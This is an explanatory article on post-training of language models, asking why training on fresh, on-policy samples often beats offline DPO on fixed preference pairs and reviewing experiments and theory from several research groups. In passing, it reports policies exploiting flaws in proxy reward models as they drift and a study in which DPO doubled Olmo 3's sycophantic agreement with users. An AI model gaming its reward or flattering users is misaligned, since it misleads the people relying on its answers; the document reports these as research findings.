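# Post-training gains that can be reproduced but not explained

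## What post-training does and what would count as an explanation

Post-training is all the training that turns a pre-trained language model, which only predicts text, into an assistant or an agent. Developers often find that one post-training method reliably beats another, but they have no agreed explanation for some of the most dependable gains.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports one such gain. It compares two copies of the same model, trained using the same human judgements about which of two responses is better. One copy learns directly from the judged responses. The other generates its own responses, a scoring model fitted to the same judgements ranks them, and the copy learns from the ranking. With the same algorithm and number of training steps, the second copy performs better, even though sampling adds no human judgements to the data.

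Gaps like this are common in the field. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that a stage of reinforcement learning tends to smooth a model's rough edges, but that the exact reason is "not well-known in the literature". Lambert also notes that many prominent laboratories have relied on rejection sampling, in which developers train a model on the best-scoring of its own responses, but that nobody has published a standard account of why it works so well.

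### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a large body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

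Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model to predict the next token, but they calculate the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, only on the response tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became the field's template, used around 10,000 such examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

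We can treat the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Post-training moves probability from some responses to others.

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so developers next ask labellers to compare pairs. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two scores predicts the labellers' choice:

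$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the labeller prefers the first response, and a one-point lead for that response means a 73% chance.

Then comes reinforcement learning (RL). The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less so. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

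$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. If the policy moves far enough from π_ref, it can produce nonsense that scores well.

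When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, it can replace the reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the update makes those two more likely, but if all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

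Few developers now run these stages once and in this order. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model with a round of SFT, a long round of RL, another round of SFT on some 800,000 examples, and then more RL. Many of those examples were filtered responses from the RL-trained model. In several recent recipes, including Xiaomi's and NVIDIA's, developers train separate specialists and merge them through on-policy distillation, in which teacher models score each token of the student's own responses. A gain that appears at the end of such a pipeline is harder to explain because it could have started at almost any point in it.

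### Direct preference optimisation, the shortcut

RL requires keeping several models in memory and sampling constantly during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and, in its original form, no sampling during training. Its derivation is short and shows why the opening result is puzzling.

The RL objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its reward:

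$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Computing this directly is impractical, because Z(x), the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the policy: r equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The formula for human preferences uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z term cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

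$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs, where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected. In words: work out how much more likely the preferred response has become since the start of the stage, on a logarithmic scale, and subtract the same figure for the rejected one. The larger the difference, the smaller the loss. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round produce the biggest updates.

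The loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the preferred response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives the same loss. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities in practice, and that some researchers suspect the freed probability goes to responses that no labeller judged.

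In theory, DPO and RL against a reward model aim for the same policy from the same data. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RL in their own tests, on models of up to six billion parameters. DPO also works on fresh samples. The current model produces several responses, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst go into the same loss. The winning copy in the opening example was trained this way. The other copy was trained with the same loss on the original human-judged pairs, so the choice between RL and DPO cannot explain the difference between them.

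### Whose responses, and how fresh

Researchers describe such differences with two pairs of terms that are easy to confuse. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as a human writer, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Training is online when sampling continues during training, and offline when developers fix the dataset beforehand. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole classification on the on-policy/off-policy distinction and treats the online/offline distinction as related background.

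Training is usually both online and on-policy, as RL normally is, or neither, as with SFT on human-written answers. But a teacher model that writes new answers every hour provides online data that is off-policy for its student. The standard setup for DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs sampled from the SFT model. This data is offline throughout, but it is on-policy for the first update because the policy has not yet changed. It becomes slightly more off-policy with each later update.

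RL data also becomes outdated as the model changes. The mathematics behind most RL algorithms assumes that every response comes from the current model, but Lambert explains that strictly meeting this assumption would slow training badly. Developers commonly take one to four update steps on a batch before sampling again, and large systems generate responses on one set of machines while training on another, so the samples lag behind the model. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can assign a token slightly different probabilities. Many algorithms compensate by weighting each token according to how much more or less likely it has become since sampling, and they limit the size of this correction.

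A batch sampled yesterday from a model that has barely changed since is therefore strictly off-policy but nearly on-policy in effect. Large training systems depend on such data being close enough to on-policy. So being on-policy is a matter of degree, and anyone who credits a gain to it should be able to say roughly how stale the data could get before the gain disappeared.

### Two directions of distance

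The usual measure of how far one policy is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity in the penalty term above. For distributions P and Q,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The sum weights each response by its probability under P, so responses that P never produces add nothing to it, however often Q produces them.

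Suppose a model can greet a user only with "Hello" or "Good morning", and we compare it with a target policy it is supposed to match.

| Chance of "Hello" / "Good morning" | KL(target‖model) | KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| Target 50/50, model 99/1 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Target 99/1, model 50/50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the upper row, the model almost never does something the target does half the time. Forward KL, KL(target‖model), penalizes this heavily. If the model never said "Good morning", forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL, KL(model‖target), would rise only to 0.69. In the lower row, the model keeps doing something the target almost never does, and reverse KL is larger than forward KL.

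Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising forward KL from the example data to the policy, which most heavily penalises failing to give probability to something in the examples. Maximising the RL objective amounts to minimising reverse KL from the policy to the exact solution that appeared in the DPO derivation, which penalises the policy for producing what that solution would not. Estimating forward KL requires samples from the target, while estimating reverse KL requires samples from the model itself. This is one reason that arguments about regularisation and arguments about fresh sampling often overlap.

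### Three levels of understanding

Claims to understand a training gain vary a good deal in strength. In a hypothetical case, a company trains two versions of a customer-service assistant, one with an old recipe and one with a new recipe. The old version gets 10% of refund calculations wrong and the new one 6%.

The lowest level is a difference that others can reproduce. Other teams rerun both recipes with new random seeds and different starting models, and find the same gap. This rules out many chance results. Lambert cites the developers of the open model Olmo 3, who found that scores on most of their post-training tests had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when they kept the test set-up constant, so a one-point gain from a single run may be noise. But if the new recipe has a lower learning rate, more varied prompts and shorter worked examples of refunds, anyone can copy it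 without knowing which of those changes to keep.

At the next level, the company isolates the factor behind the gain. It takes the old recipe and shortens only the refund examples, and the error rate falls to 6%. Changing only the learning rate or only the prompts does nothing. The company can now drop the parts that don't matter, but it still can't tell whether shortening the examples will work for tax questions, because the gain has at least two possible causes. Short examples may contain fewer mistakes for the model to copy, or the training software may average the loss within each response, which gives each token of a short example more weight than a token of a long one.

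A mechanism is an account of how training changes the model, and it must predict when the gain will appear and when it will fail. In the refund case, the two stories imply different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet, in which the software averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. If the extra weight is responsible for the gain, the gain should vanish; if the shortage of mistakes is responsible, it should survive. Suppose the gain vanishes, and the company then uses the weighting story to predict correctly which examples are worth shortening for a new model and a new task. The company would then understand the gain well enough to apply that understanding to cases it has not tested. A story that fits only the existing results does not provide this understanding.

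The opening puzzle has passed the lowest level and partly reached the next. Swamy and colleagues held everything fixed except the training data, but the two sets of data differed in who produced the responses and also in who ranked them, labellers in one case and a reward model in the other. For the remaining step, researchers have mostly looked to three families of explanation:

- **On-policy sampling:** training on the model's own current responses corrects the mistakes it actually makes, where someone else's responses may teach it about situations it never gets into.
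- **Implicit regularisation:** among the many policies that would score equally well, some training methods have a built-in tendency to end up with one close to the starting model, and so they disturb less of what it could already do.
- **Exploration:** repeated sampling turns up good responses that the model rarely produced before, and training then makes them common.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that makes a useful behaviour reliably reachable from training that improves behaviour already within reach. Exploration matters most for the first kind. If exploration were the main source of a gain, training should help little on prompts where the starting model already gives good answers most of the time.

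These families may be compatible. Fresh sampling might be what keeps a model close to where it started. On-policy sampling would then be the isolated factor, and implicit regularisation would be at least part of the mechanism.

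## Direct comparisons of fresh samples and fixed preference data

One way to find out why fresh samples help is to train the same model on fresh and on fixed responses, then give the worse-performing run whatever is thought to have helped the better one. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) to test five hypotheses.

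The advantage of fresh samples would be unsurprising in most reinforcement learning, because the agent receives the true reward for its actions. But in preference training, the online learner receives only a fitted model's scores, and errors in those scores could easily have cancelled out any benefit from sampling.

### The gap under controlled conditions

Tang and colleagues simulated a human labeller, because a training run that keeps producing new responses cannot keep going back to people for labels. They took four public preference datasets: OpenAI's on summaries, Anthropic's on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For each task they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to estimate which of two responses people would prefer. They then used the golden model to relabel every pair, and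 treated its labels as the truth from that point on.

The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a smaller "proxy" preference model first learned from those pairs. The policy then sampled two new responses to each prompt, the proxy picked a winner, and the policy trained on the result. Policies and proxies had 770 million parameters each. Both kinds of training used the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO):

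$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right] - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The square brackets contain the same difference as in DPO, but this loss reaches zero at a set margin (5 when β is 0.1) and rises beyond it.

Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's quality against its KL divergence from the SFT model to compare policies that had drifted equally far. They measured quality as the win rate against a strong fixed opponent, as judged by the golden model. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy drifted, because a policy that trains for long enough starts to exploit the flaws in its proxy or its dataset. Online training did better at the same drift and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. It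 did so with fixed settings, while the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths. Tang and colleagues did not equalise compute, and online training uses more of it.

### Five explanations and their tests

Coverage is a natural explanation. An online policy changes as it trains, so over a whole run it may produce a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. The test was to give an offline learner everything that the online learner had seen:

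1. Tang and colleagues ran online training as usual and saved every batch of 32 prompts, along with the sampled responses and the proxy's verdicts.
2. They trained a new copy of the SFT model offline on the saved batches in their original order. With the same starting point, data and loss, this copy should repeat the online run, and it did, apart from small numerical differences.
3. They shuffled the saved data and trained further copies on it, with several learning rates and values of β.

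The shuffled data has exactly the same coverage as the online run, so if coverage were the explanation, the copies in step 3 should have matched the online policy. On most datasets they did little better than ordinary offline training, though on Chatbot Arena they came much closer to the online result.

Steps 2 and 3 differed only in the order of the data, which could matter for two reasons. In the original order, each batch holds responses that the policy was likely to give at that point in training, and the batches progress from worse responses to better ones. Shuffling destroys both patterns. Tang and colleagues took their design from Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), who had one RL agent learn passively from the data that another agent was generating. The passive agent struggled even though it received the data in the original order. This is some evidence against the idea that the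 progression from worse to better responses is what helps, though it comes from a rather different kind of learning. Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling and found that performance fell only once the data was well out of order.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the problem was the quality of the fixed responses. They sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy better than the one that generated the data, but here it produced a much worse one. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data-generating policy gives every possible response some chance of appearing.

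Pairing a response from step 800 of the online run with one from step 4,000 did not help either, even though these pairs had more contrast than two samples from the same good policy, which might be too alike to teach much. Pairing an SFT response with one from step 800 worked better, roughly as well as the original dataset. The original data was also close to what the SFT model would write, since that model had trained on both responses in every pair. Pairs seem to have been useful when they included at least one response that the model being trained was likely to give.

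The third hypothesis concerned classification accuracy. DPO and IPO in effect train a policy as a classifier, which picks as the winner whichever response has gained more probability since the SFT stage. Proxy models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%, so online training does use a more accurate classifier. But among offline runs, a policy's accuracy was almost unrelated to its win rate, and the online policies, which wrote the best responses, classified the dataset's pairs slightly less accurately than chance. Tang and colleagues did not try a less accurate proxy, so it is still unclear whether the proxy's accuracy helps the online run.

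They also found how a policy can be good at classifying responses but bad at writing them. The dataset's winning responses became less likely in every run, and their probability fell fastest in the offline runs. As with DPO, the loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the probability of the losing responses falls even more. Other responses then become more likely. An online policy will soon sample those responses, and the proxy can give them low scores.

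That suggests the contrastive loss may be responsible, since it pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down. Tang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that fine-tunes only on the preferred responses. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, the exception being Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled data did about as well as online training, so coverage could account for the gap after all.

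The last candidate explanation was policy size. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly, while the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank much faster on two of three datasets. The shuffled-data result is therefore clearest for small policies trained with a contrastive loss, and it may not hold for today's far larger models. The preferences were also simulated, with one golden model providing both the training labels and the final evaluations, so the experiments included none of the disagreement found among human labellers.

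### How stale the samples can be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sample freshness on a larger model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unlike in the comparison by Swamy and colleagues, every response came from some version of the same model, and each task used one judge for all runs: an answer checker for mathematics and a reward model for ordinary chat requests. The runs differed mainly in how often the researchers updated the sampler, the copy of the model that writes the responses.

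| How often the sampler was updated | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval 2.0, % wins |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9 | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | – | 58.5 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| Every step, with GRPO in place of DPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The two columns come from separately trained models. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to compare answers with a reference model's, and adjusts for length.

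On mathematics, a sampler up to 100 steps out of date did as well as a completely fresh one. The differences among the fresher methods were within the margin of error, and all of them beat offline DPO by several points. On chat requests, a lag of 100 steps made training too unstable, but a lag of 10 worked. These figures give a first indication of how stale data can get before the gain disappears, and they are consistent with the finding that a little shuffling does no harm. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that on-policy DPO beats off-policy DPO.

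Freshness may not have been the only difference, though. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the sampler, which weakens the constraint keeping the model close to its starting point. Their error margins come from sampling 50 answers per problem, not from repeating the training. Online training on chat requests alone, which produced the large gain on those requests, also cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

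### Where fresh samples help less, or hurt

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) examine when fresh samples matter in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They conclude that on-policy sampling should help a lot when the reference policy rarely produces good responses, and that older data should do nearly as well when the policy already produces them often.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect of fresh samples using artificial rewards based on response length, so the true score could be calculated exactly. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best ones were very unlike what the model usually wrote. In another, the best length was the average length in the data. They varied freshness by sampling between 64 and 256 responses at a time and training on 64 per update, so some responses in the larger batches came from an older version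 of the model by the time they were used. Fresher samples led to faster learning when shorter was better. When average was best, freshness made little difference, and some of the freshest runs were unstable. Freshness mattered most in a third task, where shorter was again better and the preference data consisted mostly of responses cut to unusual lengths.

Training on old samples and training repeatedly on the same samples turned out to be different problems. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm that limits the influence of outdated samples, performed about as well with eight updates on each batch of samples as with one. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more.

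Tajwar and colleagues also found that training does not always make winning responses less probable. Their probability fell in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many different models, gave more probability to the winners and less to the losers. The researchers attributed this to the larger model's capacity and to clearer differences between the paired responses. So the falling likelihoods in the Google DeepMind study are a common but not inevitable result of offline training.

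Fresh data can also be the worse choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained several models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback responses or on the model's own samples. They labelled both sets with the preference model PairRM. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate after one round of training.

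| Model at the start of the round | UltraFeedback responses | Its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | +0.2 | −1.6 |

For Zephyr, the order made a large difference. Its win rate reached 33.3% after a round on UltraFeedback followed by a round on its own samples, but only 19.2% after two rounds on its own samples.

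Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that has not yet learned what people prefer needs varied examples, which its own samples do not provide. Once it has roughly learned these preferences, it needs good examples, and its own samples are good enough. To separate these properties from freshness, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. These responses added 5.4 points for the SFT-only Zephyr, far less than UltraFeedback did, and 8.6 points after a round on UltraFeedback. In that second round, good responses from another model produced about two thirds as much gain as Zephyr's own samples, so freshness can account for at most about a third of the gain.

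Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a model is in before training it. PairRM compares the model's own responses with those in the fixed dataset, and if the model's own win more than half the time, the model is considered ready for on-policy data. The win rate was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for the SFT-only Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, all consistent with the training results. The test failed for a Zephyr that had already trained on its own samples. That model scored 0.58 but gained 8.5 points from UltraFeedback and only 5.5 from on-policy data. Sun and colleagues attribute the miss to the lower quality of Zephyr's samples, although the test was meant to detect that. With another contrastive loss, Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it moved from UltraFeedback to its own samples, although the test had classed it as ready for on-policy data.

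### Large gains from weak, fixed pairs

Some fixed datasets work far better than any of this suggests. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model from which the Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 8B. They trained it with DPO on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, always treating the 3B model's response as the better one. Nobody judged the responses, and none came from the model in training. The 3B model averaged 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 before this training and 63.4 after it. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data instead, which relies on much larger models and on GPT-4o's ratings, raised its score to 63.0.

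Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses, the "delta", even when neither is better than what it could write itself. Their clearest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

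For a simple classifier, they prove that this can work. Treat each classifier as a vector whose accuracy depends only on its angle to an ideal vector θ*. Let θ_c be the better of two poor teachers and θ_r the worse, all scaled to length one. Then

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \cos(\theta_c,\theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r,\theta^*) > 0$$

A step towards the better teacher and away from the worse one therefore points partly in the right direction, no matter how bad both teachers are. The step also adds the teachers' errors, but with enough dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors, so the student improves if training stops early enough.

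The proof does not cover language models, and the experiments with them have puzzling exceptions. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gain grew with the difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of the difference within a pair, beyond its size, make it useful.

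Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, come close to the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently helped, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derive the policy that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss perfectly:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

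where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But the formula also leaves room for delta learning. With β at 0.1, the exponent is ten, so a response only 1.2 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes about six times as likely relative to one equally common in both. The experimental results are partly compatible too. Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses much worse than the student's own gave smaller gains, and that quality stopped mattering much only above the student's level.

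The Allen Institute has since used delta learning at scale. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the model's scores on every evaluation task, while DPO on pairs that ranked those same responses above ones from Qwen3 0.6B brought strong gains in mathematics and coding. Smaller models have benefited less. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two such sets of pairs improved Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by less than 0.2 points on average, compared with 3.2 for a mixed preference dataset.

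Benchmarks can also miss some effects of such training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often Olmo 3 agrees sycophantically with users across its training stages. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage, which the benchmark gains did not reveal, and stayed high through the RL that followed. Delta-learning pairs raised the rate more than pairs judged by a GPT model did.

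### A reproducible difference with known exceptions

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and several universities have found an advantage for fresh samples with different models, losses and tasks, so the difference is reproducible. The experiments that varied only the age of the sampler come close to isolating freshness as a factor. The exceptions are harder to predict, because the two available rules can give opposite predictions. Phi-2 rarely writes a good answer, so it should need on-policy sampling more than the other models by the reasoning of Tajwar and colleagues, but should avoid it by the reasoning of Sun and colleagues. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Phi-2's own samples did make it worse at first.

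The difference may come from how the researchers sampled. In the length experiments, they drew new samples from the model every few updates, and slightly shorter responses scored slightly better, so the model could move in small steps to responses far from its original ones. With Phi-2, they drew new samples only once per round, and UltraFeedback already contained answers from much stronger models. If this explains the difference, the value of fresh samples depends on the model, the quality of the fixed data, and whether the model can improve gradually. A developer with a new model and a new task would still have to compare the two kinds of data to find out which works better.

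## What theory says about the value of sampling from the current model

With a good theory, developers could predict when fresh samples help and skip that comparison. In the opening example, however, a simple argument suggests that they should not help at all. A reward model fitted to human judgements cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the judgements and the pre-trained model already did, and offline training uses both. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. Sampling adds no information about preferences either, because the policy generates the new responses and the reward model only estimates how a labeller would have ranked them.

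The usual argument for training a model on its own mistakes is also weaker for language models than in other settings. As Swamy and colleagues point out, a language model normally cannot delete a token it has already written, whereas a robot that drifts off its path can learn to steer back.

### Two routes to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent, and leave out the reference policy for now. Offline training picks the policy that makes the human choices most probable, treating the log-probability of a response as its score:

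$$\pi_{\mathrm{off}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_i \log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^i\mid x^i) - \log\pi(y_l^i\mid x^i)\big)$$

Online training first fits a reward model from some set R with the same formula. It then looks for the policy with the highest average score plus entropy H(π), a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r\in R} \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x^i,y_w^i) - r(x^i,y_l^i)\big), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{on}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi)$$

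The theorem states that π_on equals π_off if R contains exactly the functions log π for the policies in Π, and if every maximisation is exact. The proof is short. Both fits maximise the same formula over the same set of functions, so the reward model must be log π_off. Since H(π) is the average of −log π, the online objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{off}}(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})$$

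which reaches its maximum of zero when π is π_off.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and labellers prefer A 80% of the time. Offline training gives A a probability of 0.8. A reward model scores A higher than B by log 4, about 1.39, and the best policy for that reward model also produces A with probability 0.8.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RL with a KL penalty also agree when the reference policy is restored, as long as the network can represent the best-fitting of all possible policies. Neither result requires the dataset to be large or varied. If online training works better in practice, at least one of the assumptions must fail in a way that favours it.

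### A gap where the theorem allows none

Swamy and colleagues designed their experiment to come close to these conditions. They trained open Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 pairs of summaries judged by humans. They trained the reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model as the policy. For the online data, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, all before training rather than continuously during it.

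The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to a human-written one, as Swamy and colleagues report it.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters, % | 2.8 billion parameters, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

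The online runs had no extra training, since even online DPO after offline DPO takes only as many steps as two offline passes. With 600 test posts, each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, so the gaps of six or seven points are probably real, but the two online results for the larger model are too close to rank. The comparison did not control for how the pairs were chosen. Each online pair was the best and worst of 25 candidates, while the human-judged pairs were not selected for such a strong contrast.

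Several explanations failed when Swamy and colleagues tested them. One was that extra samples might make the optimisation easier, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. If so, more samples should help further. Sampling on additional posts nearly tripled the online data, but the win rates rose by only about half a point, to 56.6% and 61.2%.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the gap between online and offline training arises because reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. They replaced the human-judged pairs, which came from many different models, with pairs that the SFT model had written and GPT-4o had judged. If this explanation were right, the gap should have shrunk on the narrower data, but online DPO still raised the offline policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

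They also found that reward models handle unfamiliar responses better. An ordinary reward model was better at picking the best of several new summaries than a policy that used its own log-probabilities as scores. But the reward model was already better at predicting human choices on familiar data. That advantage could explain the result on new summaries, but it is itself unexplained, since both models had learned from the same pairs and started from the same network.

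### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

The hypothesis that survived is that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues illustrate it with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but to produce one, a policy has to pick the right direction at every point.

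For a language model, the difficulty lies in the early tokens. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose its first token in view of everything that might follow. After a partial response s, the value of adding token a is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} \exp r(x,y)$$

and the best policy chooses each token with probability proportional to exp Q. Even if r is a simple rule, Q may be complicated, because it adds up every possible ending. DPO has to learn Q directly. In principle one can convert a reward into a policy and back, but going from the reward to the policy means solving a hard RL problem.

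This matters only because large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, including implicit regularisation. Online training would then be a narrower search than offline training, which has to search among all policies. Online training fits a simple reward model, then uses RL to find the policy that scores highest under it. On this account, implicit regularisation matters because of its effect on the reward model, not because it keeps the policy near its starting point.

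If the hypothesis is right, the gap should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, so very little could follow the first token. Online DPO improved on the offline policy by 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

The other task used ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a human-written summary hidden from the model. A perfect judge would need access to the hidden summary, and a model with that access could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score on this task, which went from 0.354 to 0.352. For ordinary summaries, a small reward model also picked the best of several candidates about as well as a much larger one, which suggests that judging them does not require a large network.

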